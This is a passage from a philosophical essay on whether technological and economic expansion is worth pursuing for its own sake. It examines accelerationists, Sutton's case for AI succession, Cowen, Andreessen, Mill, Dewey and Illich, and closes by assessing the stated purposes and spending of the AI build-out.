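2. Markets and technology speed each other up, and together they increase intelligence.
3. Intelligence is worth increasing, whoever has it and whatever they use it for.
4. Therefore, people should not hold the process back for the sake of human purposes.

Jacques Camatte, who thought capital had escaped human control, would have accepted much of the first two steps. He would have disagreed with the third, since Mackay and Avanessian report that he concluded people should abandon the whole arrangement.

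Land defended that step in blog posts of the 2010s. He argued that any agent, whatever it wants, has a reason to become more intelligent, and that final values have only ever arisen in nature from instrumental ones that outgrew their original purpose. Parental love, for example, presumably spread because it helped animals to leave descendants, and parents now love their children for their own sake. But a miser's love of money develops in the same way, so this kind of origin can't show that a means is worth pursuing for its own sake. And if every agent needs intelligence for its other aims, that shows that intelligence is useful to agents with aims, not that it would be worth having without them.

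Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, objects that Land treats a historical tendency as a principle about reality and overlooks the labour, law and colonial violence behind it. Land has not moderated his view. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recounts that on his first visit to San Francisco since the mid-1990s, Land was particularly taken with a chief data officer who was working to replace himself with AI. Land welcomed the boom as "holy, holy, holy capitalism".

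### From physics to a duty

The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, reach a similar conclusion from thermodynamics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), who wrote under pseudonyms, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are successive results of this tendency.
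3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People should follow the "will of the universe".
5. Therefore, people should speed up the growth of technology and intelligence.

The first step draws on the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation. A result behind that work is that a change that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. When Q is 10kT, the ratio is about 22,000. This explains why ash doesn't turn back into a log. It doesn't imply that matter will usually settle into the arrangement that releases the most heat, because how often a change happens also depends on how hard it is to start, which is why a log can lie in a shed for a century without burning.

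Even if the physics were right, the fourth step would not follow. G. E. Moore made this objection in 1903 to Herbert Spencer, who Moore thought had slipped from "more evolved" to "better". A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will supply nutrients to younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about the nitrogen cycle, that does not justify refusing to treat her.

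The argument also changes its terms. In the early steps civilisation turns free energy into entropy, but later it turns free energy into "utility". A forest fire releases in an afternoon energy that the trees stored over decades, so anyone who only wanted entropy quickly should prefer the fire. Beff Jezos and bayeslord could answer that a living forest, or a civilisation that reaches the stars, dissipates more energy in the long run, but thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer more dissipation in the long run to faster dissipation now.

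Their case against central planning is better and doesn't depend on a cosmic purpose. They argue that officials use simple models of complicated systems and suppress the variety from which a society could learn. They cite Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. But fitness here means reproductive success, and antibiotic-resistant bacteria can be fit in this sense while harming people. Variety helps a society find what succeeds, but people still have to judge whether that success is good for anyone.

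### Technology as the next stage of the universe

Kevin Kelly, who helped launch *Wired* magazine, takes a gentler view. In *What Technology Wants* (Kelly and Myers 2010), a talk he gave on the day his book of that name appeared, he calls the sum of all technologies the "technium" and compares it to a super-organism. He says it wants things only as a plant wants light, without awareness, and has slight but growing autonomy. He thinks it continues long evolutionary trends towards qualities such as complexity, diversity, specialisation and choice. A reviewer in *American Scientist* doubts that all the qualities he lists are compatible and asks, for instance, whether more ubiquitous technologies will increase beauty.

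Kelly argues that we have an obligation to increase the number of technologies in the world, for two main reasons. The first is that everyone is born with a particular mix of talents, which some people can't use because nobody has yet invented the right tool. We would not have had Mozart's music, for example, if he had been born before the piano and the symphony. The second reason is that every new technology, however people misuse it, adds a choice that did not exist before.

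Kelly admits that the balance of good over bad is small, perhaps a tenth of a per cent a year, but says that this compounds over centuries. At that rate, doubling takes about 693 years. If the bad outweighed the good by the same margin, civilisation would lose half its value in about the same time. Nobody can measure the benefits and harms of all technology that precisely, so the argument depends on Kelly's claim that a new choice always tips the balance towards good. But a new choice can remove old ones. Once most families in a town drive, the shops may move to the ring road, and people who used to walk to them no longer can.

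Kelly also calculates that three-quarters of the energy used in the United States goes to servicing technology, since most of a car's petrol moves the car and not the driver. This is weak evidence that the technium has its own agenda, because the driver has to move the car to move himself. It is also doubtful that Kelly supports Land's view. A collection at organism.earth quotes him as saying "Technology wants what we want", and he values expansion mostly for what it lets people do.

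Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, goes further. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect AI, or people augmented by it, to succeed us:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
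4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

This is an argument that succession will happen. To argue that we should welcome it, Sutton takes "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds, which unlike children can be understood and deliberately improved. He thinks we should be proud of this. In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he again called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride.

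Inevitability is a poor reason for pride, since everyone's death is inevitable too. This step may also be less inevitable than Sutton thinks. His first premise is that nobody can coordinate a halt, yet NUS News reports that he urges people to resist calls for centralised control. There is little reason to resist those calls unless such control is possible, and if it is possible, his premise is false.

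Patel accepted the four steps but not the attitude. He said that a Russian in 1900 might have wanted change but should have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton replied that the present state of humanity is pretty bad, that we should avoid feeling entitled to the future because we were here first, and that change should be voluntary. The last condition is important because it gives people a veto over change that nothing in the universe otherwise guarantees them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase "the point of view of the Universe" to say that one individual's good matters no more than another's. For him, what mattered from that point of view was still how lives went, not any interests of the universe itself.

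### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

Nick Bostrom devised the case in which the strong version is hardest to defend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters. It produces economic miracles with nobody there to benefit, and he compares it to a Disneyland without children. Ten years earlier, he had described how such a society could arise. In that scenario, digital workers can be copied and edited, and owners keep whichever versions do the most work for the least computing power. Versions that play or daydream use more computing power, so owners stop running them. If consciousness also takes extra computing power, owners may stop running conscious versions too.

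Someone who thinks intelligence is worth increasing whatever it is for should be pleased with this society. Few people are, and even the founders of e/acc avoid saying they are. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* claims that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence because conscious minds would outcompete it. The founders think consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, but they give no evidence that it provides a competitive advantage that machinery using fewer resources could not match. Evolution gave birds feathers and flapping wings, but engineers have built aircraft that fly faster with neither.

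Another reply is that our successors might have welfare of their own. Mourning the end of human control would then be like a Neanderthal deploring *Homo sapiens*, and we would need a reason beyond loyalty to our own kind to put human beings first. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, which would be a serious charge if such systems can be harmed.

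The reply supports expansion only if we have reason to think that the successors can feel, or have welfare in some other way, and that their lives go well. Cleverness alone doesn't establish that they have welfare, and success in multiplying is no evidence that they live well. Farmed chickens, for example, number more than 20 billion, but that doesn't show that their lives are good. Large numbers also don't strengthen the case for expansion if we can't tell good lives from bad ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the successors live well, a 10 per cent chance that they live equally badly, and an 80 per cent chance that they feel nothing. The expected gain is zero whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion.

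Succession could still harm people alive now. Parents generally hope that their children will outlive them, but do not expect to be displaced by them. Population ethicists dispute whether the happiness of new beings can make up for harm to existing ones, and someone who believes in succession has to argue that it can or show that nobody will be harmed. If the reply succeeds on every point, it justifies expansion by the welfare it brings to the successors, which makes expansion a means again, as it was for Descartes, but with a different beneficiary.

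### Growth as the objective and rights as the constraint

The American economist Tyler Cowen defends growth because it benefits people. His book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which he summarises in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019), recommends commitment to sustainable economic growth and to absolute human rights. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the book's principle: "Inviolable human rights, where applicable, should constrain the quest for higher economic growth."

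Cowen therefore makes growth the objective, partly for the sake of welfare, and constrains it with rights. The constraint resembles Nozick's, but Cowen does not say which rights are absolute and calls the concept a placeholder. His account therefore leaves open whether the family beside the power station could keep its house.

Cowen starts from the difficulty of comparing one person's gains with another's losses, since most policies produce both. But he thinks almost everyone is better off in a much richer society, such as Denmark today compared with Denmark in 1930. He concludes that, over a long enough period, we can judge growth to be good without settling how to weigh the gains and losses it involves.

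The length of the period matters because growth compounds. At 2 per cent a year, income doubles in about 35 years, and at 1 per cent in about 70. After 140 years, a country growing at 2 per cent has 16 times its original income, while one growing at 1 per cent has 4 times. Cowen says that if the United States had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's.

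Discounting would remove most of this advantage. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit 140 years away counts for less than a nine-hundredth of the same benefit today. Cowen argues that well-being doesn't matter less merely because it comes later, although a company may sensibly discount money. His practical advice is less extreme than readers might expect from the arithmetic. He says people should save, invest, build good institutions and look after their families, and governments should pay for public goods and avoid redistribution that damages growth.

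The figures also describe income, and a rich person usually gains less from another pound than a poor person does. If each doubling of income adds one unit of welfare, the faster country gains 4 units in 140 years and the slower one 2. That is a large difference, but much smaller than the difference in income, which is 16 against 4. Cowen concedes that beyond a certain level of comfort a utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more wealth. He relies on other values, such as creativity, discovery and tolerance, which he thinks are also more common in richer societies.

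Sustainability matters as much as growth. Suppose the faster country runs a 1 per cent risk each year of a collapse that leaves it with nothing. It has about a 24 per cent chance of surviving 140 years, so its expected income is 3.9 times the original, slightly less than the slower country gets without that risk. Cowen says his book is weakest against the fear that progress always reverses. He also admits that the book gives little guidance about animals, which human growth may harm.

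### Where growth and welfare part

Cowen wants governments to maximise Wealth Plus rather than GDP. Wealth Plus also counts leisure, environmental sustainability and other things that GDP leaves out. If everybody worked 60 hours a week instead of 40, output might rise by up to half, but Wealth Plus would subtract the value of the lost leisure, which somebody would have to decide. A Cato Institute reviewer doubts that people could agree on that value, and cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a few reasonable conditions at once.

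Cowen faces a problem whether he defines Wealth Plus broadly or narrowly. If it includes everything that makes life go well, it can't diverge from welfare, but "maximise growth" is then not much more definite than "make life better". If it includes only what statisticians can measure, the advice is definite, but officials who are rewarded for raising it may neglect everything else, as the schools neglected writing. A compromise is to use measured growth as a guide and check regularly whether people's lives have improved with it, though this weakens the commitment to growth.

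The investor Marc Andreessen sees less need for such checks. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He considers technology the only lasting source, because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so he concludes that people should deliberately accelerate technology. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) defend the manifesto's argument in a conversation that his firm reissued on 1 January 2026.

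His best evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. An economy like that passes the gain test easily, because improvements reach the people who use them. But Nordhaus estimated how innovators and their customers divide the benefits, and he didn't subtract harm to third parties.

Andreessen presents growth as a means of serving people, though a critic at Gizmodo reads the manifesto as a plea for growth for growth's sake. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but insists that the machine "serves us", whereas Land values it even if it doesn't. But Andreessen allows almost nothing to count as evidence that it has stopped serving us, because he says that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. By that reasoning, a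 resident who shows that a new plant has made her ill has shown only that more technology is needed. Someone who reasons this way will pursue growth much as if it were an end in itself, even while valuing it as a means.

Andreessen wants everybody to reach the energy consumption of the developed world and then to use a thousand times as much. If 8 billion people each used a thousand times the American rate of roughly 9 kilowatts, they would use about 72,000 terawatts in total. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, equal to about three-fifths of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and would warm the planet by tens of degrees even if power stations emitted no carbon. Andreessen expects people to settle other planets, but those who remained on Earth would want to keep the increase there well below a thousandfold.

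## When a changed purpose is a loss and when it is an improvement

A resident who wants the town's power network to grow for its own sake probably wanted it at first for light and heat. Critics of technology usually treat this kind of change as a loss, like that of the miser who comes to want money for itself instead of for what it can buy. But many people who learned to read to get through school now read for pleasure, and few would call that a loss. The critics therefore need a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

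### Mill on money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill held that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. His opponents replied that people also desire virtue for its own sake. Mill agreed, but said that such people desire virtue as part of their happiness.

Mill used money to explain how a means can become an end. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. People come to associate it with those things and then want it for itself, often more than they want to spend it. Mill thought the same had happened with virtue, which people first valued because it led to pleasure and protected them from pain. He did not regret such changes, because life would have few sources of happiness without them. An acquired pleasure can also last longer than a primitive one and even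 be more intense.

Mill thinks money and virtue become ends by the same process, so he distinguishes them by their effects on other people. The love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to the rest of society, while he thinks nothing makes a person more beneficial to others than loving virtue for its own sake. He therefore wants us to cultivate the love of virtue as far as possible, but to tolerate the love of money only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness.

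On this view, the townspeople's pride in their power station is part of their welfare. Suppose that, with the original technology, pride adds 2 to welfare for each unit of capacity. The best capacity is then 6 instead of 5. The sixth unit lowers ordinary welfare from 25 to 24 but raises pride from 10 to 12, so total welfare rises from 35 to 36. If only the five directors feel the pride, and it adds 0.1 per unit, the best capacity is 5.05. Mill would give expansion final value only to the extent that somebody enjoys it.

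In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that Mill contradicted himself by saying that people desire money for itself and also that they desire nothing but pleasure. Coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings. Mill could answer that the miser desires the pleasure of possessing the coins, but then the coins are a means to that pleasure. The objection damages Mill's proof that happiness is the only end, but it does not affect his reason for preferring virtue to avarice, which depends on what each does to other people.

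### Why people lose sight of an end

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *Philosophy of Money* (1900) that it is often useful to forget what a task is for. Attention is limited, and thinking about the final purpose leaves less of it for the work in hand. We therefore promote an end best by treating the means as if it were the end. An electrician repairing a live cable should think about the cable, not about the children who will do their homework by the light it powers. Simmel thought people could never have got beyond the most primitive tasks if they had needed to keep the whole chain of purposes in mind.

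The risk grows as the chain gets longer. Competition and the division of labour add steps between a person's work and its final purpose, and most people join a chain that others started long before. Suppose there is one chance in ten, at each step, that people carry on with a task after it has stopped serving the next step. A chain of six steps then has about a 53 per cent chance of still serving its end, and a chain of twelve has about a 28 per cent chance. (The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the failures are independent.)

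Money was Simmel's most extreme case of a means becoming an end, because it is a means to almost everything and has hardly any other use. He thought enthusiasm for technology involved a similar mistake. Because electric lamps are far better than oil lamps, people come to believe that lighting itself is enormously important, when what matters is what they can see by it. The value of a telephone call depends on what the callers have to say. An engineer can be right that the town's new turbine is an excellent turbine and still be wrong about how much the town needs it.

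His example of a standing army is less convincing. He describes it as a means that has displaced its end, since governments build up huge forces and then try at all costs not to use them. But an army that deters an attack achieves its purpose without fighting. A border can be quiet whether or not the army is deterring anyone, though, so generals can justify an army of almost any size.

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, called a motive functionally autonomous when it has grown out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. Allport compared an adult's motives to a tree, whose life is continuous with that of its seed although the seed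 no longer feeds it.

William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few instincts, objected that habits like walking and dressing do not become motives, however well people master them. Allport replied that only unfinished skills and interests drive people. A learner is eager to master driving, but once she can drive without thinking, she does it to get somewhere. Science and craftsmanship keep motivating people because nobody ever perfects them. Expansion may last so well as an aim partly because a company that pursues it, like Marx's merchant, never finishes.

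Some of Allport's evidence is weak. He reports that workers who sped up to earn special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended, but they may have feared that slowing down would annoy the foreman. Incentives can also have the opposite effect. In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci found that students he had paid to solve puzzles spent less of their free time on them after the pay stopped than before it began.

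Even if Allport is right about how motives develop, his theory does not show which of them are worth having. His examples include the mother who grows to love a child she did not want, the businessman who ruins his health for plans he no longer needs to carry out, and the prisoner who comes to love his shackles. Each has a motive that outlasted its origin. We therefore cannot judge whether the love of driving is worth having just by showing that it began with an advertisement or that it is now sincere.

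### Dewey on revising ends

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people had no good reason to treat their original ends as fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he took activity, rather than rest, to be the normal human state. Children are always moving, even when they have no goal, and their impulses can be directed towards many ends. People therefore form ends while already doing things, and can form better ones as they see the results of what they do.

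In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey used a comic story by Charles Lamb about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners happen to taste the meat and like it. From then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and burn the houses down. Dewey argued that this would be sensible if an end had its value regardless of the means to it. It is absurd because the owners have not considered what they destroy to get their dinner or whether they could cook it some other way.

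People do not always need to compare ends. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey describes a man who at different times enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating and earning money. Each has its own value, and he has no reason to rank them until they conflict. McDonald quotes Dewey's view that people need valuation when they have to bring about something lacking or protect something under threat. The founders of the electricity company had no reason to weigh cheap current against clean air until smoke drifted over the town.

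If the townspeople then decide that they want both warm houses and clean air, they have changed the company's purpose and improved it. The founders chose cheap heat before anyone knew what it would involve, so keeping to their charter would mean ignoring what the town has learned since.

Dewey also considered "end in itself" a self-contradictory term, but the pork story does not show that it is. The owners are foolish because houses matter to them too. If they valued houses only as a means to something else, and that only as a means to something further, it would be hard to say why losing a house was bad. Someone who believes in final value can accept that every end requires sacrifices and that people should know what those are before they pursue it. That is enough to show that an original purpose has no authority just because it came first.

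The original purpose can have authority for other reasons, such as a promise. If a farmer sold his land cheaply because the company promised to heat the village, the directors owe him something even after they think of a better use for the land. Dewey could count the broken promise among the consequences, but the farmer would probably say the directors owe him the heat whatever the consequences.

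Winner's directors also fit ends to means when they persuade the town to want all-electric kitchens, a process Winner called reverse adaptation. They take the plant as given and look for an aim that will keep it in use. Dewey's townspeople, by contrast, revise their aim because they have learned what they lose by pursuing it, and they remain free to drop the means.

### When the system has shaped the wants

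That difference can be hard to see afterwards, because the townspeople may be happy with their electric kitchens. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined why such satisfaction may prove little. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He no longer wants them, so if we count only satisfied desires, he loses nothing by going without. Elster called a preference like the fox's adaptive. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he meant an unconscious response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, as opposed to a Buddhist's deliberate training to want less.

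Elster gives two reasons why a theory based on satisfying people's desires fails here. If preferences adapted completely, any choice would satisfy them, so the theory could not help us choose. It also seems wrong for the fox's contempt for grapes to justify giving them to somebody else.

Suppose a town council must choose between trams and roads, and 70 per cent of residents will come to prefer whichever it builds. A survey ten years later would find a large majority in favour of the council's choice, whichever it was. The council could truthfully report that it gave people what they want, but the survey would be no evidence that it chose well.

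Not every preference that follows experience is adaptive in this sense, since somebody who tries driving may discover advantages she had not known about. Elster suggested checking whether the preference reverses when the person's situation does. If a man prefers the country when he lives in the country and the city when he lives in the city, he is adjusting to his surroundings. If he has tried both and prefers the city wherever he lives, he has probably learned something. This is a good test for people who can still manage either way of life. It is less reliable for a driver who has grown unfit or no longer knows the bus routes, who may still prefer the car because she can no longer do without it.

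In the electric kitchen example, households start wanting what a company has to sell. This also differs somewhat from sour grapes, in which the fox stops wanting what he cannot have. But the households' satisfaction is weak evidence too, for the reason Winner gave about needs that advertising creates.

### Illich's sum

In *Energy and Equity* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich tried to judge the car without relying on what motorists say they want. He estimated that the "model American male" spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car to travel 7,500 miles. Those hours included driving, sitting in traffic, looking for parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. His average speed was therefore about 4.7 miles an hour, compared with Illich's figure of three to four for walking.

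His other figures agree reasonably well with these. Sixteen hundred hours a year is 4.4 hours a day, which he rounds to four. That is about 27 per cent of a sixteen-hour waking day, and he gives 28. A distance of 7,500 miles a year is 20.5 miles a day, and elsewhere in the essay he says the habitual passenger covers twenty.

The figure of 1,600 hours is harder to accept. Illich does not break it down, and he admits there was little research on how vehicles affect people's use of time. A man who averages 25 miles an hour covers 7,500 miles in 300 hours. That leaves 1,300 hours for parking and earning the money, which is nearly two-thirds of a 2,000-hour working year. American households have usually spent 15 to 20 per cent of their budgets on transport, which suggests 300 to 400 hours of work. Adding 100 hours for parking and delays brings the total to 700 to 800 hours, or 9 to 11 miles an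 hour. Illich's figure could therefore be about double what it should be, but even then the motorist goes no faster than a cyclist.

There is also a risk of counting the same hours twice. An article on Resilience says Illich looked at the time Americans spent building cars and roads as well as paying for them. Drivers' payments cover the car workers' wages, so a calculation for the whole country should include either the hours spent building cars or the hours spent earning the money to buy them.

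Illich adds that people in countries without a transport industry do the same on foot, using only 3 to 8 per cent of their society's time. They may move as fast as the motorist, but they don't travel as far. At four miles an hour, someone who walks for 8 per cent of a year's waking hours, or about 467 hours, covers fewer than 1,900 miles. Walking the motorist's 7,500 miles would take 1,875 hours.

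Illich would reply that much of the extra distance is no benefit. He argues that ambulances allow clinics to move further away than anyone can carry a sick child, and that fast vehicles "create remoteness which they alone can shrink". If a bakery one mile away closes because most customers now drive to a supermarket five miles away, each resident travels five times as far for the same loaf. But a woman who drives 40 miles to see her sister makes a visit she could not easily have made on foot, and dividing miles by hours does not distinguish her trip from the longer trip for bread.

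The calculation also leaves out advantages of cars, such as comfort, room for luggage and passengers, and mobility for people who cannot walk far. It omits harms too, including noise, fumes and, as Illich notes, the hours people spend in hospitals, traffic courts and garages because of cars. He also treats every hour as an equal loss, though an hour of work may be more pleasant than an hour in a traffic jam.

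An average also hides differences in pay. Suppose two people each drive for 300 hours and own the same car, but one must work 400 hours to pay for it and the other, who earns four times as much, must work only 100. By Illich's method, the poorer driver travels at 10.7 miles an hour and the richer one at 18.75.

### Four tests for a changed purpose

People first bought cars to reach places more easily. Many now love driving itself, and planners have often treated fast traffic as a goal in its own right. The arguments so far suggest four tests of whether such a change is an improvement:

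1. People would endorse the new purpose if they knew how it arose.
2. They could still choose otherwise.
3. Those who bear the cost share the benefit.
4. The new end still answers to somebody's welfare.

Whether someone still endorses a motive after learning its origin is a fair test because, as Allport's examples show, a motive can have a poor origin and still be worth having. A driver who learns that a clever advertisement first interested her in cars may keep driving. If she learns that the council scrapped the trams and that she stopped missing them only afterwards, she may want them back. But her answer depends on what she can imagine. Illich says that the habitual passenger can no longer imagine himself in any other role and can only demand more and better transport. A child who grew up after the trams had gone has nothing to compare with the car.

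The test of choice comes partly from Elster, who argued that if a person is free not to do something, necessity cannot have shaped her wish to do it. Illich explains how people can lose that freedom even when many firms compete to serve them. An industry has what he calls a "radical monopoly" when it becomes the main way to meet a need that people used to meet themselves. In parts of South America, people walked comfortably in sandals or barefoot until schools, employers and public offices began to turn away anyone without shoes. A commuter whose suburb has no buses can choose between a Ford and a Chevrolet but cannot go without a car.

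A change that fails this test is not necessarily a loss. Once a city has sewers, households are not allowed to go back to cesspits, and hardly anyone wants to. Fewer people die of cholera, and that evidence of improvement doesn't depend on what residents have learned to like.

Mill's complaint about the love of money leads to a test of whether the people who bear a system's burdens also share its benefits. Illich describes the few car owners in Bombay who could reach a provincial capital in a morning, but whose cars held up thousands of bicycles and pedicabs in the city. A car-owning suburb does better on this test because most people who put up with the traffic also drive. But children, and adults too poor to own a car, still breathe the fumes without the benefit of driving.

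The last test is the easiest to pass, because almost any purpose makes somebody happy, even if only the person pursuing it, like the miser. A change that fails this test has nothing to recommend it. For example, a highways department might keep widening an empty road because its traffic model predicts growth that never comes, and the work might bore even its own engineers.

| Case | Would people endorse it? | Could they choose otherwise? | Do those who pay also benefit? | Does it serve anyone's welfare? |
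|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who restores old cars at weekends | Yes | Yes | Mostly, apart from the neighbours | Yes |
| A commuter in a suburb without buses | Probably, but with little to compare | No | Largely | Yes |
| A car owner in Illich's Bombay | Yes, though the cyclists might not | Yes, but the cyclists cannot avoid the traffic | No | Yes, the owner's |
| A department widening an empty road | No | Yes | No | Hardly |

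The commuter and the Bombay owner show why counting how many tests each case passes would be misleading. The owner passes more of them, since he chose his car freely and is glad of it, but he does more harm to others. His approval is good evidence that the car suits him but no evidence that it suits the cyclists. The commuter's approval is weaker evidence even that the car suits him, although it may serve him and his neighbours very well. To find out, we would have to look at things that don't depend on what he has got used to, such as his health and how often he sees his friends.

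The council could also restore the choice by running buses through the suburb for two or three years, at a price and frequency that people could rely on. Some commuters might then sell their cars. If most kept driving, their preference would mean more than it does now, but the council would have spent money on many empty buses.

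## What the AI build-out is for and what it has returned

The AI build-out is the construction of data centres, chip supply and power capacity for training and running AI systems. The companies paying for it say it will benefit people greatly, though most of the benefits are still to come. In the town example, a board that built for future benefits made the same choices as one that valued capacity for its own sake, until the forecast changed. We can therefore learn more about the companies' aims from what would lead them to build less than from their stated reasons for building. They may also care mainly about profit and treat both welfare and capacity as means to it.

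### Stated purposes

OpenAI states in its charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. By its own account, OpenAI's objective is human welfare.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law requires the company to balance this purpose against the financial interests of its stockholders and the interests of other people its conduct affects. Simon described this kind of arrangement, a set of requirements with no single goal. It doesn't fix how much weight each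 interest gets, so a director who gave the stockholders nine-tenths of the weight and one who gave them a tenth could both claim to be balancing.

Google's mission is to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful, and Meta's is to build the future of human connection and the technology for it. Neither mentions AI, but people in their AI laboratories have been more direct about it. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, who wanted to "solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else". Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory, gave its goal as "human-level AI". The paper says that confusing means with ends is endemic in this kind of AI development. That criticism fits LeCun's phrase better than Hassabis's, which treats intelligence as a means but doesn't specify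 the end.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission in its tax forms. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* recounts that the forms for 2022 referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The forms filed in late 2025 omit both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Gioino (2026) reports concern that the company will now give safety less weight. But the wording in the 2025 forms comes from OpenAI's charter, which has a separate commitment to safety, and Siddarth and colleagues had already quoted that wording as the company's mission in 2021.

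The missing clause about money is more informative, because its absence matches what the company did. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation that left its non-profit foundation in control and gave it a stake worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that both the business and the foundation would advance the mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* interprets the charter as placing financial goals below the charitable purpose. Those goals are harder to separate from that purpose when the foundation's wealth grows with the business.

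### What would lead them to build less

None of these documents gives a size at which building would stop. OpenAI's charter comes closest. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and gets close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This would end the race between the two, but building would continue because OpenAI's engineers would then be working for the other project.

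In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects periods when companies and governments will have to solve serious safety or social problems "before proceeding further". He is vague about who decides that this condition has been met. He also says that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing capacity, or "compute", while its revenue is relatively small because of a belief in universal prosperity.

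In an earlier and more specific post, *Abundant intelligence* (September 2025), Altman proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. With 10 gigawatts, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. He argued that nobody wants to choose between the two, so we should build. The factory would produce the 20 gigawatts for both projects in twenty weeks. In a year it would produce 52 gigawatts, about 27 times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025, and the two examples don't explain the other 32.

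Altman could name other uses. The lack of a stopping point is only weak evidence that the build-out has become an end in itself. People who build hospitals have no final hospital in mind either, and nobody thinks they value hospitals for their own sake. It is more useful to look for a finding that would change the plan.

In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

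The conclusion depends mostly on the claim about value. If intelligence follows the logarithm of spending, each further step requires ten times the total spending. Suppose that spending 1 unit produces benefits worth 20, and that each step only doubles them. Spending 10 produces 40 and spending 100 produces 80, so the net benefit goes from 19 to 30 to minus 20, and a sensible investor stops at 10. If each step multiplied the benefit by 20, the net benefit would rise with every step. Evidence that further steps were bringing only modest gains would therefore be a reason to build less, and a company that ignored it would no longer be acting on Altman's argument. Altman gave no measurements of value in the post, and the "socioeconomic value" he wrote about might rise while many people's lives got no better.

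### Spending and returns

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do most of the building. Their capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined planned spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion planned as of January. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but data centres account for much of the increase.

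The companies can no longer easily pay for this out of what they earn. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish financial site, reports that they invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations brought in. In the same months of 2025, they had $144 billion left over after investing. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have stopped buying back their own shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that investment by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short.

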